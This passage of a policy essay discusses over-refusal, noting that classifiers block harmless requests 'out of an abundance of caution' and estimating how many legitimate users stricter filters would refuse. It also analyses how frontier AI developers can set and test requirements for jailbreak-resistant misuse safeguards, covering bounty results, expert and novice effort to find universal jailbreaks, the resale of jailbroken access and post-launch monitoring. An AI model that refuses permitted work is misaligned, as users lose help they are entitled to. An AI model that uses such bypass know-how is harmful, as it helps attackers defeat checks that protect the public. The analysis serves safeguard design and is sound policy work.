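Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind states a safeguard requirement in hours, money or attempts. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". Google DeepMind requires evidence that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an "acceptable level", which its own governance bodies judge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the frameworks of five companies, including OpenAI, sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits.

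Anthropic's words "reliably" and "sustainably" rule out some jailbreaks that matter less. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that keep working across many questions and leave the answers accurate. It admits that it could be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without more help, in which case a jailbreak that worked only briefly would be enough.

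The closest thing to a measurable requirement is Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic tested early versions of these in its 3,000-hour bounty and its public demo. But matching the old classifiers doesn't keep the effort an attacker needs constant. If someone invents a better attack, as AISI did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, both old and new classifiers can become easier to beat while the new ones still meet the requirement.

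A developer could work out a required number of hours from the share of attackers it wants to deter. On Righetti's persistence curve, to leave only a given share of attackers, safeguards must add

extra work = length of project × (1 ÷ share that remains − 1)

If a project takes 60 working days with an unguarded model and the developer wants to deter 90% of novices, safeguards must add 60 × (10 − 1) = 540 working days. If the project takes three days, as a simple cyberattack might, safeguards need to add only 27. Righetti drew the curve for biological attackers, so the 27-day figure is less reliable.

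Testing against such a requirement would take thousands of hours. At eight hours a day, 540 days is 4,320 hours per novice. A test that finds nothing supports a lower bound of only about a third of the hours spent, so the developer would need nearly 13,000 hours of unsuccessful attempts by novices. Experts could do the test faster, but the result would then depend on how much slower novices are.

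| Assumed ratio of novice to expert time | Expert hours the safeguards must withstand | Hours of unsuccessful expert testing needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 432 | About 1,300 |
| 100 | 43 | About 130 |

AISI's experts needed about seven hours for a well-defended model in 2025 and about six for GPT-5.5. Both times fall far short in both rows. Claude Fable 5's bounty of more than 1,000 hours would be enough at a ratio of 100 but possibly not at a ratio of 10, even if every participant was an expert. Whether a model passes or fails the same test could therefore depend on a ratio that nobody has measured, which is a good reason to measure it before writing hours into a policy.

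### Rules for jailbreaks that spread

A required discovery cost stops protecting against novices once somebody publishes a technique, so the developer also needs a rule for spread.

The most cautious rule is to assume that every jailbreak someone discovers will become public. The developer then doesn't have to guess whether a finder will keep quiet or who else has found the same jailbreak. But this rule can greatly exaggerate the risk. In the invented example of annual risk, the developer would plan for 0.88 extra successes a year instead of 0.14. Anthropic's experience also suggests that many jailbreaks stay private. Between May 2025 and February 2026, its bounty hunters and outside testers found several, but it knew of no public universal jailbreak for its strongest classifiers. Most of these finders had good reasons to keep quiet, because the bounty programme requires a non-disclosure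 agreement and pays up to $45,000.

Assuming that jailbreaks will be published would also penalize developers for testing. Each jailbreak a developer found would count as if every novice had it, so a developer that didn't look for jailbreaks would seem safer. And if everyone is presumed to have a jailbreak, the only ways to reduce the risk are to make the model less capable or restrict who can use it. Biologists and security engineers would then lose help they need because of a leak that may never happen. That loss is probably acceptable for a model that could help novices cause a pandemic, but not for one that could help them write phishing emails.

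Setting a minimum effort to discover an attack for each tier is more flexible. A developer could require a lot of effort for novices and accept that experts will need less. Testers can also check the figure before release, which makes it harder for a company to argue that it has met the rule when it hasn't. The main weaknesses are that the ratio of effort between tiers is uncertain and that one forum post describing an attack can make the test results irrelevant to novices.

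Making it harder for attackers to discover a way past safeguards usually means blocking more requests from legitimate users. In its announcement of Fable 5's return (copied in Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it blocks some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous "out of an abundance of caution". Suppose a service gets 100 million harmless requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.05% of them. A stricter classifier that refused 0.5% would block another 450,000 requests a day.

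Developers can avoid blocking some legitimate users by exempting people they have checked. As of February, Anthropic had exempted a few hundred people from its biological classifiers, not counting authorised government users. Each exemption gives attackers another way around the classifiers, since they can pose as a legitimate researcher or steal an exempt user's access key. Anthropic therefore reviews organisations before exempting anyone and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. Exempting every biologist would solve most of the problem for legitimate users but would be much harder to police.

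A cap on how long a public technique may keep working deals with spread more directly. Anthropic published something similar in 2025, when it wrote that it expected highly effective, public universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 36 to 73 days a year. The risk depends heavily on how those days are distributed. Someone with a long project would keep losing access if the days were scattered, but could finish the whole 60-day project if all 73 came in one block. A cap should therefore limit the longest continuous period as well as the yearly total.

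A cap on repair time is fairer than a rule that depends on the behaviour of strangers, because the developer controls how quickly it repairs its system. But a cap is hard to meet. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak by February, but it admitted that repairing the privately reported ones had taken longer than it hoped. A strict deadline might also lead to crude patches that block only the known text of a jailbreak, as OpenAI's 2023 update to GPT-3.5 seems to have done. A cap also covers only techniques the developer knows about, and it gives little protection against crimes that need one afternoon of help.

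The remaining option is to reassess the estimate only after a specific event, such as the publication of a jailbreak, the sale of jailbroken access, or the release of a cheap tool that does the prompting. This has almost no effect on legitimate users between such events. However, attackers can act before the developer reassesses, and the developer may never learn of a sale in a private group.

Anthropic's policy already uses a model's capability as a trigger. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a new analysis without waiting for the next regular report. The policy doesn't require this when someone publishes a new jailbreak, although Anthropic says in its February report that it watches for them. The Fable 5 shutdown shows what can go wrong when a trigger has no agreed response. A rule should specify which test follows each trigger,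 who runs it, and what happens to the model in the meantime.

The resale of jailbreaks should be a separate trigger for revising a threshold. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would buy a private universal jailbreak on the black market, partly because every buyer would have to keep it secret instead of reporting it for the bounty. That argument holds only if the seller hands over the text of the jailbreak. Customers of a subscription service like the one ThreatDown found reselling Grok never need to see that text, so they have nothing to report.

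For most harms, the best rule is probably to assume that attackers can use only public techniques. The rule would also define which events start the countdown to revising a threshold, and would include an estimate of the effort needed to discover a new technique, in a form that software can easily check. Developers can reserve the assumption that new techniques are published immediately for the few harms where a single success would be a catastrophe.

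### Whether safeguards can stop skilled users

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. Developers can't reliably check requests or answers, because both can take any form and models don't behave predictably. When defences improve, researchers look for new jailbreaks. He doubts that developers will win this contest soon, if ever.

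Attackers can also avoid the safeguards on hosted models by switching to an open-weight model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, so one that seems safe today may become dangerous when someone finds a better way to unlock its capabilities. Rescorla agrees that safeguards are modestly effective on company-hosted models. But he thinks they can at most push well-funded attackers onto open-weight models, where the attackers have to supply their own computing power and get slightly worse results.

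He would therefore focus on limiting the damage. For chemical and biological weapons, that means restricting precursor materials, detecting attempts to buy them and screening requests to synthesise dangerous agents. For cyberattacks, it means protecting critical systems such as hospitals and power grids, and funding security work on widely used open-source software. AI could help by rewriting old code in programming languages that prevent common flaws, although people would find it hard to review so much new code.

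AISI's results for GPT-5.6 mostly support Rescorla's view of experts. They also cast doubt on Anthropic's recommendation for new chemical and biological weapons, which calls for safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. No published test shows that any public model meets that standard, and Anthropic says it can't commit to it unilaterally.

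One reply is that safeguards can be worthwhile without stopping experts, because the extra effort makes most other attackers give up. How many give up depends again on the ratio of novice to expert time. Suppose experts need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, and novices with a 60-day project have to find their own. If novices take 100 times as long as experts, the search adds 88 working days to their project, and the persistence curve predicts that 59% of them will give up. If they take ten times as long, it adds about nine days, and the predicted share falls to 13%. Safeguards that require work for every answer would deter far more of them.

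Delay also gives the developer more time to notice an attacker. If someone misusing a model has a 1% chance of being caught on each day of work (an invented figure), the chance of being caught is 45% over 60 days and 70% over 120. Clumsy attempts to get past safeguards probably raise the daily chance, because they leave refusals in the logs.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring works. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described operations that it had detected and disrupted since December 2025, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one attempt to copy a stronger model's abilities. The safeguards on the stronger models, Fable and Mythos, may not explain this pattern, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the months covered and most Mythos users were selected partners. Skilled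 attackers may also have gone unnoticed.

The reply fails where an open-weight model is good enough, as for some hacking tasks, because there is no account to monitor. For tasks that only closed models can do, safeguards delay attackers by roughly four to ten months, until open models catch up. Rescorla's defences take much longer than that to build. The delay is more useful if somebody is using it to secure hospitals and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Otherwise, it is hard to justify to legitimate users.

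A sensible policy would set different requirements for different levels of attacker skill. For novices, it can require that safeguards take a lot of effort to bypass, and require testing to check that they do. For expert teams, it should be written on the assumption that some will bypass the safeguards. It should therefore require monitoring that is likely to catch a long project, and restrict access to capabilities that would be catastrophic in these teams' hands.

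### Revising the estimate after launch

Every number in a threat model starts to go out of date when the AI model is released. The intervals in this table are rough judgements, but they show which parts need attention most often.

| What to retest | How often | Tiers | Sign that the estimate has gone stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreaks and attack toolkits | Daily, using software | Novices | A public technique works on most harmful requests |
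| Black markets and paid services | Monthly | Novices and trained individuals | Jailbroken access costs less than the assumed discovery cost, or a private jailbreak sells for more than the bounty |
| Effort to find a new universal jailbreak | After each major change to the model or classifiers, and at least every six months | Experts and a sample of beginners | The time falls by half, or testers succeed with a method that didn't exist last time |
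| Open-weight alternatives | After each major release | All | An open model can do a task that the threat model assumed only closed ones could do |
| Help gained from the model | After each clear jump in ability | Novices and trained individuals | The model alone does better than people with the old model did |
| Number, intent and persistence of attackers | Yearly | All | Banned accounts or police cases show a different mix of people |

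Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Google DeepMind tests new frontier models before release but promises to review its framework only once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year, so a threshold that made sense at one annual review could be badly out of date by the next.

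Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level of capability, as a warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Developers could do the same for safeguards. If a policy required safeguards to withstand 500 hours of attack, a result of 1,000 hours could trigger repairs while they still met the requirement.

Retests have to cover every product that gives people access to the model. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that all three block the same content. Even so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report revealed that it had left its biological filters off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anyone misusing the model in those conversations would not have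 needed a jailbreak to get past those filters, however long red teams had tested the public version.

A lack of jailbreak reports can also be a bad sign, because the bounty hunters may have left for a better-paid programme. In that case, the developer has learned nothing about its safeguards. If reports stop while 100 people are still trying, the safeguards have probably improved. Anthropic tracks its number of active bounty hunters, which has averaged more than 100 a month since May 2025. A developer should also compare its bounty with black-market prices, since someone who can sell a jailbreak for twice as much has less reason to report it.

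Sometimes the evidence isn't good enough to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its best models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. By August it was acting as though they could, according to a summary on Webull. This is reasonable because large uplift trials take months, and wrongly assuming that the models can't give such help could be disastrous. By the same reasoning, a developer should revise its estimates when the evidence becomes less clear, without waiting for proof of danger.

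Thresholds also need revision, and a company that revises its own has an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It said the new wording better fitted the threat it was worried about. Zvi objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help. More generally, he expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies should sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants much stronger reasons when a release is close.

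A developer could answer this objection by applying both the old and new wording to the next model it releases and publishing both results. If the results match, the change did not affect the decision. If only the old wording would have required stronger safeguards, the developer should apply those safeguards to that model and start using the looser rule with the one after it.
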